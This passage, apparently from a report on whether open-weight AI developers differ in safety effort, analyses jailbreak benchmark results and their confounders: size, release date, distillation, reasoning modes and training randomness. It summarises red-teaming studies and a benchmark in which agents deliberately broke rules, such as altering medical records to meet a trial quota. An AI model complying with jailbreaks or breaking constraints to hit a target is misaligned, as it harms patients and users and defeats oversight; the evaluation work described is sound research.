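Google may still deserve credit for Gemma's safety. Li and colleagues tested the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions, which are much less likely than the 1-billion version to pass a safety test by misunderstanding the prompt. The 27-billion version was among their five safest models, which is better evidence of good alignment work than the 1-billion version's results in the Cisco conversations.

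Knowing what share of the attacks the 1B model understood would settle the question. By the earlier formula, if it understood only 30%, a multi-turn ASR of 26% would mean that it complied with about 86% of those it understood, which is close to Mistral's 93%. If it understood 90%, it complied with only about 29% of those, and there would be a much stronger case for crediting Google. Someone with access to Cisco's transcripts could estimate the share by sorting Gemma's harmless answers into real refusals and answers that had drifted off the subject.

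### What a size-matched comparison would need

In these studies, the five families have no model size in common. The largest Gemma model has 31 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's own models have hundreds of billions, and the small models under DeepSeek's name are retrained Qwen and Llama models. Testers could measure several sizes per family and compare developers where the sizes overlap. Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral all have models between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Testers would need to compare DeepSeek's own models separately with the largest Qwen and Mistral models.

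For models like Mixtral, testers would have to match both total parameters and the number used for each token, because the total can be several times larger. Matching on only one could make the same model look unusually weak or strong for its size.

Testers should run every model uncompressed on their own machines, with the same sampling rule and answer length. If a model is too large for that and has to run through a hosting service, they should run one smaller model both locally and through that service to measure how much the service changes the attack success rate (ASR).

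Testers should use plain requests, fixed jailbreaks, attacks that adapt to the model, and conversations, and report a separate ASR for each. An average would hide the reversals seen in StableLM. Testers would need about 770 prompts per attack type, eleven times as many as Wang and colleagues used, to measure the difference between two models to within 5 points when their ASRs are near 50%.

Testers also need to measure comprehension directly. They could put harmless requests into the disguises used for harmful ones and count how often each model carries them out. If a model can't produce a cake recipe when asked inside a complicated role-play, its failure to explain a crime in the same role-play is no evidence of safety training. Judges should record refusals, irrelevant answers and harmful answers separately, since the attack success rate (ASR) counts both of the first two as failed attacks.

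## Release date, and separating it from the developer

The models in the Cisco tests differed in age as well as size. Mistral Large 2 came out in July 2024, Llama 3.3 in December 2024, Gemma 3 in March 2025, Qwen3 in April 2025 and DeepSeek V3.1 in August 2025. Leaving out the very small Gemma model, the attack success rates in conversation fall from the oldest model to the newest. Chance alone would put four models in this order one time in 24, Llama and Qwen were less than a point apart, and DeepSeek doesn't fit the pattern on single messages. Even so, release dates may partly explain the apparent differences between developers.

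Newer models could be safer for at least three reasons that require no extra investment from their developers. If so, good results on safety tests would be weaker evidence that a developer invests in safety.

### Why a later model can be safer for the same effort

Safety researchers publish their methods and data, so a company training a model in 2026 can download collections of harmful requests paired with refusals and follow methods that others spent years developing. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) lists better techniques for training safer models among the important developments of the preceding year. With the same staff and budget, a developer that reads this literature should get a safer model than it could have made in 2023.

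In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on a wide range of risks and found a pattern that fits this explanation. Nearly all the models did well on long-established risks such as hate speech and illegal activity, and much worse on newer ones such as AI agents that act with little supervision. Tong and colleagues think developers' fine-tuning data now covers the older risks thoroughly. It's also possible that developers spend most of their own money on the risks that the press and regulators have watched longest.

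Later developers can also benefit from safety work that other companies have already done. If a company trains its model on answers from another company's model, and some of those answers are refusals, its own model learns to refuse too. This may have happened with Mistral 7B through its public datasets. Web pages collected since chatbots became popular also contain refusals, so a recent base model may have seen many before post-training starts. But training on another model's answers doesn't reliably pass on that model's safety. DeepSeek's R1 distilled models were among the most vulnerable in the Huawei comparison.

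Finally, developers can train new models on old attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, reports that attacks that adapt to the model succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, all released before 2025. It raises the possibility that newer models do better because their developers trained them on HarmBench. Advanced multi-turn attacks and attacks that combine several techniques still succeed more than half the time.

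Deniz and colleagues, for example, tested models against PAIR, an attack published in 2023 in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. On a scale where 100 is the best score, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scored 11, while four of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, from early 2026, scored 98 or 99. Alibaba had more than two years to prepare for PAIR before releasing those models, about a year longer than DeepSeek had before R1.

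Some recent models give fewer unsafe responses with a jailbreak than without one. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the average share of unsafe responses across all systems rose from 11.1% on plain prompts to 18.7% under attack, but the share fell for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. These models may have learned to recognize the wording of jailbreaks and refuse because of it.

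In the same benchmark, the average increase under attack was 7.6 percentage points, down from 19.8 in the previous edition. MLCommons warns against treating the drop as evidence that models became safer, because it had changed the models, the prompts, the attacks and the evaluators. Testers have to run old and new models through the same unchanged test to measure the effect of release date.

### Trends within families

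If time alone made models safer, each family should improve from one generation to the next. Gemma's record is less tidy. Mitra ran the automated attack search three times on each of four generations, with a different random starting point (a seed) each time, and also sent each model the 400 text-only HarmBench prompts as they stood:

| Generation | Release | Parameters | ASR under evolved attacks (mean ± standard deviation) | ASR on unmodified prompts |
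|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2024 | 7 billion | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 9 billion | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 12 billion | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | 31 billion | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 4.6% |

Safety got worse with Gemma 3 and recovered with Gemma 4. All three Gemma 3 runs had higher rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs each isn't strong evidence. Two of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three separate the high results from the low ones completely, so chance alone would produce such a split 10% of the time. Mitra therefore doesn't claim statistical significance. The results on unmodified prompts are better evidence. With 400 prompts per model, the 95% margin for a difference between rates this low is about 4 points, and Gemma 3 was 6 to 7 points worse than the generations before and after it.

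The judge is another reason for some doubt. It agreed only weakly with the larger Llama model on which answers were harmful (a kappa of 0.15), though that check covered only answers the judge had scored highly.

Size is a bigger problem, because Mitra tested a larger model with each new generation. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Gemma 3 was far safer at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion, so some of Gemma 4's apparent recovery could come from its size. Size is less likely to explain why Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2, since those two models are much closer in size.

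Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 may have done worse because it was the first generation to handle images, which required changes to the architecture. The cause could also be a different mix of training data, a new post-training recipe, or a more capable model for the search to exploit. The higher rate would not mean, in any of these cases, that Google had spent less on safety.

Alibaba's Qwen went through a similar dip at almost constant size. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares models of seven or eight billion parameters on the AdvBench requests, first plain and then with jailbreaks. The table gives the share of safe answers, so higher is better:

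| Model | Release | Safe, plain requests | Safe, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | July 2023 | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | August 2023 | 100.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | November 2023 | 54.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | 94.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 99.0% | 75.6% |

Qwen's share of safe answers under jailbreaks fell by more than half between 2023 and 2024, then recovered most of that loss by 2025. Qwen3-8B was safe only 52.0% of the time with long reasoning switched on. Llama 2, the oldest model in the table, was the safest.

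Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, monitors models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. Its first quarterly report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that risk from the DeepSeek and Qwen families had risen and then fallen over the previous year in the first three areas, while OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low-risk throughout. It also found that models across the industry refused harmful chemistry questions hardly more often than a year earlier.

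These trends are hard to compare with attack success rates, because Concordia's index depends on what a model can do as well as how safely it behaves. A model that refuses as often as its predecessor but is better at chemistry counts as riskier. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) report in *AI Safety in China* that Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and found in its August update that risk indices had risen severalfold. That could happen without any model becoming more likely to help with a harmful request.

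The most recent evidence on DeepSeek is favorable but limited. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Fangcun AI found DeepSeek's version 4.1 substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models. The article gives no figures, and it says the model sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following restrictions on how to do it. DeepSeek's earlier progress was also uneven, since Tong and colleagues found V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 tuned for long reasoning, less safe than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures.

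*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) directly compares 2025 models with their successors. The researchers, who are based mainly at McGill University and are separate from the Huawei group, gave AI agents 40 tasks in which acting honestly means missing a target. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and the agent can alter the medical records. The team ran two versions of each task and counted how often the agent deliberately broke the rules.

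Of nine pairs of models, five improved and four got worse. The smaller Qwen model's rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8% and the larger one's fell from 35.4% to 28.8%, both within sampling error. The only two changes clearly larger than sampling error were for the worse, with increases of 22.8 points for xAI's Grok and 14.9 points for OpenAI's GPT. The researchers left out DeepSeek because of their institutions' rules and tested no Gemma or Mistral models.

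The oldest of the twelve current models in that study, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025, had the second-lowest rate of deliberate violations, at 16.2%. Meta may not deserve credit for this, since a more capable model might have found a way to cheat. Maverick's average severity score was also the third highest of the twelve, which suggests that it was often careless without committing deliberate misconduct.

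Newer models do improve steadily on one kind of safety, writing secure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) followed seven families over three successive versions and found that the newest models in every family, including Qwen and DeepSeek, wrote more code that both worked and passed security tests than the first ones did. But writing secure code is largely a matter of skill, so it should improve as models become better programmers. The paper also cites earlier research in which updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen brought no consistent gain in resistance to attack.

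A new model can do worse on safety tests than its predecessor even when the developer is known for its safety work. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated attacker obtained 1,315 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 620 from its successor, Fable 5. Fable 5.1 then gave 1,282, although the researchers used only half as many types of attack on it. Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5, and Anthropic's safety effort is very unlikely to have collapsed in that time. A change in results between two releases is therefore poor evidence of a change in effort, whether the results improve or worsen.

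### The hospital-robot study

Estimating the effect of release date properly requires giving many models the same test and using a statistical model that accounts for date, size and family at once. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) does this, and is the most direct attempt to find out whether families still differ after accounting for size and date.

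In the experiment, 72 language models each controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received a list of 11 things the robot could do and a description of the room, which contained three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. It then received one of 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. Some were obviously destructive, such as tearing an alarm panel off the wall. Others sounded more like ordinary hospital work, such as giving one patient another patient's medication. The model could refuse or reply with commands for the robot.

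OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote most of the instructions, but it refused in three categories, so a smaller version of the model wrote those. GPT-5.4 judged each response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, and the violation rate is the share of responses that broke at least one. Nakao and Takemoto ran the open-weight models on their own hardware, switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, and used no jailbreaks. They checked 45 of the judge's scores by hand and found them broadly sensible, but they acknowledge that relying on GPT models at almost every stage could introduce a shared bias.

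The average violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3 to 98.1%. Models refused overt destruction and theft more often than instructions to delay an emergency response or adjust a device. The differences between families were large:

| Family | Mean violation rate | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 80.7% | 11.1 points |
| Gemma | 64.4% | 25.3 points |
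| Qwen | 63.4% | 18.9 points |
| GPT | 36.9% | 21.1 points |
| Gemini | 28.0% | 8.0 points |
| Claude | 13.5% | 5.9 points |

On these averages alone, Meta looks much less careful than Google or Alibaba. All 17 Llama models had violation rates above 60%. Gemma and Qwen have nearly the same average, and rates vary so much within each family that the average is a poor guide to any one model.

Newer models tended to be safer. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61 across all 72 models and −0.46 among the open-weight ones, where −1 would mean that every newer model was safer than every older one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, had a violation rate of 93.3%, far above the GPT average, so old and new models from one company can differ more than companies differ from each other. The trend was weaker or irregular within Qwen and Gemini. Larger open-weight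 models also tended to be safer, but that correlation was weaker, at −0.36.

Nakao and Takemoto then fitted a regression to 45 open-weight models:

violation rate = 0.692 − 0.105 × size − 0.130 × date + family term

Size is the logarithm of the number of parameters. Both size and release date are measured in standard deviations from the average of the 45 models, so a model with average size and release date has a predicted violation rate of 69.2%. The predicted rate is 69.2 − 10.5 − 13.0 = 45.7% for a model one standard deviation larger and one standard deviation newer, and 92.7% for one smaller and older by the same amounts. The 95% confidence intervals for these reductions are 5.5 to 15.4 points for size and 8.5 to 17.6 points for date, so both effects are well above zero, but the study can't establish which is larger.

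The family term is the amount by which a family's models do better or worse than their size and date predict. The regression estimated the variation in this term between families as zero, as did a second analysis using all 12,150 individual responses. In the second analysis, a model one standard deviation newer had half the odds of a violation. If the estimate is right, Llama did badly because its models were old or small, and its results don't need an explanation specific to Meta.

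### How much an estimate of zero proves

Nakao and Takemoto call the result suggestive rather than conclusive because it rests on four families. The study tested open-weight models from five developers, but the regression left out any family with only one model, which removed DeepSeek and left Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Microsoft's Phi. The study included no Mistral models, so the family with the most consistently poor results elsewhere did not affect the estimate.

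With so few families, a regression can easily miss a real difference. Suppose that families truly differed by a standard deviation of 5 points, which would typically put the best and worst of four about 10 points apart. To simplify, assume also that each family contributed 11 models, and use the residual variance in the study, 0.022, for the scatter that size, date and family leave unexplained. The estimate comes out as zero whenever the family averages differ no more than this scatter alone would lead one to expect. The probability of that is the chance that an F statistic with 3 and about 40 degrees of freedom falls below

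1 / (1 + 11 × 0.05² / 0.022) = 0.44

which is about 28%. If families didn't differ at all, the same calculation gives an estimate of zero about 60% of the time. A zero is therefore only about twice as likely with no family differences as with moderate ones. It is better evidence against large differences, since a standard deviation of 10 points would produce a zero only about 8% of the time.

The real study is less informative than this simplified version, because its families didn't contribute equal numbers of models and because release date is correlated with family. Its Llama releases (3, 3.1 and 3.2) are all from 2024 and its Gemma releases are from 2025 and 2026, so the regression can't compare Meta's and Google's models from the same period. Its estimate of how a 2026 Llama would have done depends on the improvement in other families, mainly Qwen, whose 2.5 generation also came out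 in 2024. If Meta's safety training was unusually weak, much of that weakness would look like an effect of the models' age.

The families also include models that groups other than the developer trained further. Of the 72 models, 14 had extra medical training, and most of those are versions of Llama made by other groups. At least two of the 14 belong to Gemma and at least one to Qwen, so as many as eleven of the 17 Llama entries may be medical versions. Their violation rates reflect those groups' choices as well as Meta's, which could hide a real difference between developers or create a false one.

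The models also had to answer in a rigid command format, and Nakao and Takemoto note that safety training often carries over poorly to such formats. Two developers whose chat models differ greatly might therefore get similar results if neither had trained its models to refuse requests when acting as a robot.

### When adjusting for date removes the effort

A larger study with more families would solve most of these problems. It wouldn't solve the more basic problem that developers may spend more on safety over time, in which case release date partly reflects the effort that the comparison was supposed to detect.

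A simple model shows how this happens. Let t be a model's release date in years, and let E be the effort its developer put into its safety. Suppose that published knowledge lowers the violation rate by g points a year at no cost, and that each unit of effort lowers it by e points:

violation rate = a − g × t − e × E

Now suppose that effort starts at E₀ and grows by r units a year, so that E = E₀ + r × t. Substituting this into the equation gives

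violation rate = (a − e × E₀) − (g + e × r) × t

A regression on date estimates g + e × r as a single number, so it can't separate progress that required no investment from progress due to growing investment. If the first adds 6 points a year and the second adds 4, the estimated date effect is 10 points a year. An analyst who uses that estimate to adjust for release date when comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model subtracts 20 points from the difference between them, and 8 of those points were the result of investment.

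Adjusting for release date matters little when two developers release models at the same time and increase their safety effort at the same rate, because it affects both equally. It matters a great deal when their releases fall in different periods, as Meta's and Google's do in the robot study. It also matters when one developer's effort grows faster, because a regression with a single date effect for all developers treats part of that developer's extra improvement as a general trend. Estimating a separate date effect for each family would require many more models than most families have.

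Leaving out release date also causes a problem, because the developer with the newest models then gets credit for everything it learned from others. In the robot study, Llama's average violation rate was 17 points higher than Qwen's before adjustment, and the estimated difference between families was zero after adjusting for size and date. Even without sampling error, greater effort at Alibaba could account for any share of those 17 points, from none to all.

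Comparing models of the same age avoids the need to adjust for release date. The first three models in the AdvBench table came out within about four months of each other in 2023 and have about seven billion parameters each. Against jailbreaks, Meta's model gave safe answers 86.5% of the time, Alibaba's 79.0% and DeepSeek's 21.7%. Neither age nor size can explain the 65-point gap between Meta and DeepSeek, so the developer evidently mattered, at least in 2023. These results don't show whether the difference came from effort, training method or a different idea of what to refuse, and the models are too old to reveal much about the three companies now.

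The other way to separate release date from developer is to measure safety effort separately for each release, but developers publish very little that would help. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and found published safety results for only 31. Those results also don't measure how much effort went into safety.

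Grades for whole companies are easier to find, and they don't always rise over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta rose from D to D+, Alibaba stayed at D−, and DeepSeek fell from D to F. If Fangcun's assessment is right, DeepSeek's models were getting safer at about the same time. Work published by other developers may have helped DeepSeek improve them without much extra effort, or DeepSeek may have worked on refusals in ways that don't raise its grade on the index.

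## Same base model, different training

Comparing models that share a base isolates the effect of later training more directly than adjusting for size and date, which requires many models and some strong assumptions. Models with the same base have the same architecture, number of parameters and pretraining, so a difference in safety must come from what happened afterward. Public models offer no better natural experiment, although nobody assigned the later training at random.

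### The DeepSeek-R1 distillations

DeepSeek made its R1 distilled models, released in 2025, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from R1. Li and colleagues compared five of them with the original models. When the user's prompt included a reasoning-style attack, the attack success rate on AdvBench for the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 7.9% before distillation and 58.6% after. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so sampling error could explain a difference of only about 5 points.

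The scoring may also explain a little of the difference between the two models. Li and colleagues count harmful text in the reasoning as well as in the answer, and only the distilled model reasons before it answers. They acknowledge that their judge sometimes flags reasoning that merely discusses a harmful request before refusing it.

They may also have compared the distilled model with the wrong Llama. They used Llama 3.1, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, name Llama 3.3 as the starting model. Their own comparison, with Llama 3.3, showed a smaller loss of safety on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, where the share of safe responses fell from 52.9 to 46.0%. The share fell much further, from 70.4 to 43.2%, on requests to misuse a tool for running code. On hate and toxicity, the distilled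 model was 11 points safer.

Distillation made two of the models, those built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, more resistant to attacks in the user's prompt. On SorryBench, the stronger attack in the user's prompt succeeded 16.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B when it reasoned first, and 9.0% of the time against DeepSeek's distilled version. With the attack in the model's answer, the rates were nearly equal (36.5% and 37.3%). *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested how well six distilled models identified risky content in Chinese. Their average accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 76.2% for the models they came from. One company's distillation method therefore made one model much less safe and two others more resistant to some attacks.

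The distillations also started from different kinds of models. Meta's post-training had already taught the 70-billion-parameter Llama to refuse harmful requests. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek built the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillations from base models, which had little refusal training that distillation could undo.

It is unclear whose safety effort these scores measure. The Huawei ranking counted the distilled models as DeepSeek's and placed them among the three weakest families. But most of the refusals that remain in the distilled Llama probably come from Meta's work, and DeepSeek added training in reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this training inadvertently eroded the safety that Llama already had. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier research in which fine-tuning made models less safe even when the new training data was harmless.

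The result suggests that DeepSeek put little effort into the safety of this model, because it could have tested for the loss and repaired it. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* reports that additional safety training raised the six models' average accuracy to 83.1%, higher than before distillation. The result is much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's main models. Zhou and colleagues found R1 safer than V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, on AIR-Bench (51.6% of responses were safe, compared with 38.8%) but far less safe on the code tool (49.6% compared with 82.2%).

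### Instruct and reasoning versions

Comparing two versions from the same developer avoids the question of whose effort is being measured. The closest comparison uses a single model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, since its parameters, and everything the developer spent on them, stay the same. Li and colleagues give these attack success rates on SorryBench, without their added reasoning-style attacks:

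| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, final answer only | Reasoning on, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Turning on reasoning made all three Qwen models less safe but made Zhipu AI's GLM model safer. For Qwen3-32B, more than half of the increase in harmful output came from the reasoning text, but the final answers also got worse. GLM had the highest rate of harmful output of the four models with reasoning off and the lowest with it on. A tester could therefore judge either Zhipu AI or Alibaba, which develops Qwen, to be the more careful developer, depending on whether reasoning was on.

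Reasoning helps more against attacks placed in the model's answer. Li and colleagues found that, under the strongest of these, the average ASR across the models they tested was 5.8 points lower with reasoning than without. They give examples in which a model starts from a harmful opening, reconsiders while reasoning, and refuses.

Alibaba's separately trained versions of Qwen3-Next follow the same pattern. The Thinking version is more vulnerable than Instruct without an added attack, but better at resisting attacks in the answer. This helps explain why it placed second in the Huawei ranking, which depended mostly on attacks in the answer. Ministral 3's reasoning version was consistently less safe, so the same kind of additional training can help safety at one company and hurt it at another.

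A change in how Alibaba trained its models also coincided with a large improvement in safety. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, could answer with or without reasoning. In July, Alibaba released separate instruct and reasoning versions. With the stronger attack in the user's prompt, the ASR on SorryBench was 16.8% for the original model with reasoning on and 2.0% for the new reasoning version. Li and colleagues suggest a greater commitment to safety as a cause, but they also explain that training one model for both modes is harder because the two goals compete. Separating the modes might therefore have improved safety even if Alibaba did it only to get better reasoning.

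### Fourteen medical versions

The hospital-robot study compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Nakao and Takemoto note that the groups making such models mainly want better medical performance and have paid limited attention to safety. Seven of the 14 had lower violation rates than their counterparts. Across all 14, the rate was 3.4 points lower on average (p = 0.451), so differences at least this large would be common if medical training had no overall effect.

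Although the average change in safety was near zero, there were large changes in both directions, and the direction often depended on who did the training. The UltraMedical versions of Llama were consistently safer than the ordinary Llama models. Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM, also built on Llama, were less safe than the ordinary models, as were the Aloe models, which were built on Llama and Qwen. Google's own MedGemma was less safe than the corresponding Gemma at 4 billion parameters but safer at 27 billion.

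The test may also understate how much medical training can reduce safety. Llama models averaged a violation rate of about 81%, so most had little room to get worse. UltraMedical's results are still informative because a group with no role in Meta's safety work made Meta's models safer, apparently while pursuing a different goal.

### Identically trained models

Training involves chance even when the data and methods are the same. The initial parameters and the order of the examples are random, so a developer who trained a model twice would get two different models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the Cisco researchers, measured how much this randomness affects safety tests.

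Chang, Kuo and colleagues started with DataDecide, a collection of small models from the research institute Ai2. It contains one-billion-parameter base models trained on 25 "data recipes", which are different selections and mixtures of text. Ai2 trained three base models per recipe, changing only the random seed. Chang's team then made two safety-trained models from each of the 75 base models, using the same training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150.

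Two models from the same base differ only in the order of their later training. Two models from different bases but the same recipe share their pretraining data and later training but come from separate pretraining runs. Comparing these pairs separates the effect of a particular pretraining run from the effect of the data.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. For each prompt, a judge model recorded the share of answers that were not refusals. The average correlation between two models' rates across prompts was 0.984 for twins, 0.811 for models from different runs of one recipe, and 0.779 for models from different recipes, where 1 would mean that the rates rose and fell together perfectly. Repeating the pretraining with the same recipe therefore changed which prompts worked almost as much as repeating it with different data.

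This matters for any test that relies on a few jailbreaks. The jailbreak template that worked best on a model, out of 91, also worked best on its twin 67% of the time, but on another run of the same recipe only 27% of the time. Developers can't plan for this, because even fixing the seed barely helps. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the models were only slightly more alike than models with different seeds. They attribute this to tiny differences in how graphics processors do calculations.

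Averaging over thousands of prompts reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. The judge found that the models failed to refuse about 53% of the time, and a single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's long-run average by 3.44 percentage points. Two models from different runs of the same recipe would therefore typically differ by 3.44 × √2 = 4.9 points, and 5% of such pairs would differ by more than about 9.5 points. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

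The judge also affects how much of the variation seems to come from chance. The data recipe accounted for about half of the variation in average rates with the main judge, but only 23% with Qwen3Guard, the judge in the Huawei study. With Qwen3Guard, the rest came from the pretraining run and the order of the later examples. The intervals on these shares are wide.

Error margins in family comparisons leave out variation between training runs. Under tuned attacks, Mistral 7B's 11.5-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B only just exceeded the 10.7-point margin for sampling error. If models of that size vary as much between training runs as the small models Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested, the combined margin would be about 14 points, which is larger than Mistral's lead. That estimate is only a rough guide, since none of the models they tested had more than one billion parameters.

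### Changing only the safety data

In another experiment, the researchers kept the amount of safety training the same but changed its content. Their usual fine-tuning data had 866,138 examples, of which 110,800 concerned safety. They replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public safety datasets, keeping the number of refusals of harmful requests at 52,123. They changed nothing else. With the main data recipe, the models failed to refuse 25% of jailbreak prompts on average after training on the new data, compared with 49% after training on the original. With two other recipes, the average fell less, from about 52% to between 36 and 38%.

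The researchers had predicted that the new data would make the models more vulnerable. If specialists can get the direction of the effect wrong, a developer could easily choose the worse of two datasets without caring any less about safety.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the judge made errors. When two of the researchers labeled a sample of answers, they agreed with 76% of the failures the judge had recorded under the new data. For the original data, they agreed with 53% across all 25 recipes and 75% on the main recipe, but the 75% is based on ten answers. Correcting for these errors and for failures the judge missed gives a rate of about 21% with the new data. With the original data, the corrected rate is either 26% or about 37%, depending on which agreement figure is used. The improvement could therefore be as small as 5 points.

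The new data also changed which jailbreaks worked. On this measure, models with the same base but different safety data had a correlation of only 0.558, much lower than models from different pretraining runs with the same safety data. Nearly all the divergence was on prompts from WildJailbreak, one of the sources of the test prompts. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, and the replacement didn't. A developer's score on a public test can depend on whether its safety data came from the same collection as the test prompts.

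Safety can also decline during later training. For reference, the researchers tested three successive versions of Ai2's finished chat model, OLMo 2 1B. The share of jailbreak prompts it failed to refuse was 24.8% after fine-tuning on example conversations, 38.7% after training on preferred answers, and 42.8% in the final version. The last step added no safety data. Meanwhile, the share of harmless prompts the model answered rose from 55.7% to 70.0%. The final version was more useful than the first but had a worse jailbreak score, although Ai2 had spent more on it.

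### How far a score can move at the same cost

Training and testing each model with the replacement safety data took about 32 hours of graphics-processor time, the same as with the original data. That figure excludes the work of creating the datasets, which other organizations had already done, and the work of finding out which one works better. A developer that tries ten datasets and keeps the best has invested more in safety than one that happens to pick the best first, but the two would get the same score.

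Chance could produce gaps of several points between different developers' models, and larger gaps when rates are near 50%. Choices of data and method can produce still larger ones. Switching reasoning modes changed Qwen3-32B's rate by 15 points without retraining, and distillation apparently changed a Llama model's rate by about 50. In the Cisco conversations, the rates for the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models were within about 13 points of one another. Differences that small could easily arise between developers with equal safety budgets.

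The 65-point gap between the 2023 Llama and DeepSeek models is too large to be chance, and training almost certainly caused it. But the distilled Llama lost nearly as much safety as a side effect of training for something else. Developers could help outsiders tell neglect from side effects by publishing a safety score for each stage of post-training and the amount of safety data used in it.

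## Differences in what developers want refused

Under the third premise, content policy does not cause the gaps between model families. Whether that is right depends on how much the five developers' rules differ and how much those differences can change a score.

### What the five developers forbid

Most developers set out what users may not do in an acceptable use policy, which they make binding by putting it in a license or in terms of service. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and sorted the bans into 127 categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) covers 16 policies from nine developers, along with eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and organizes them into a taxonomy of 314 risks. Together they give this picture of the five developers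 in 2024:

| Developer | Where the rules stood | Breadth | Examples of what they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama license | 44 of 127 categories | Weapons, eating disorders, unqualified medical or legal advice |
| Mistral | Terms for its hosted services | 38 of 127 categories | Weapons, eating disorders, Holocaust denial |
| Google | Separate policy for Gemma | Few rules on politics, deception and other risks to society | Practicing a profession without a license, defamation |
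| DeepSeek | Platform terms and a model license | Broad terms, narrow license | Subverting state power, some sexual content |
| Alibaba | License for Qwen-VL, an image-and-text model | No rules on content | Limits on firms with over 100 million users |

One company could allow a request that another forbade. Meta and Mistral banned sexual content only where it involved prostitution or sexual violence, while DeepSeek's ban was broader. Seven of the 30 developers explicitly banned weapons content. Google and DeepSeek did not, although their general bans on illegal activity would cover many requests about weapons.

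The rules also depended on how someone got the model. Mistral's 38 bans applied to customers of its hosted services. It released the weights of Mixtral-8x7B under the Apache 2.0 license, which has no use restrictions, so people who downloaded that model didn't agree to any of the bans. DeepSeek's platform terms covered over 70% of the taxonomy's 45 mid-level categories, but its model license addressed only five of the 17 content safety categories in any detail. Like Mixtral's license, those of Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B (Apache 2.0) and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash (MIT) don't restrict use.

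A long list of prohibited uses is weak evidence of a developer's effort on safety. Klyman found that open-weight developers prohibit 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for closed developers, and suggests that the longer lists may burden open developers less because they often can't enforce them. Meta's license prohibits military use, for example, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

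### Rules for users and rules for models

An acceptable use policy governs how people use a model. A safety test measures something closer to what Klyman calls a model behavior policy, the developer's rules on what the model itself will do.

What developers forbid users to do often overlaps with what they train their models to refuse. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 lists the risks that its safety training targeted, such as terrorism, defamation and unqualified medical advice, and these correspond to bans in the license. But many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to write something rude. And some rules for users can't become refusals, because a model can't detect whether the user works for a rival AI company or a firm with 100 million users.

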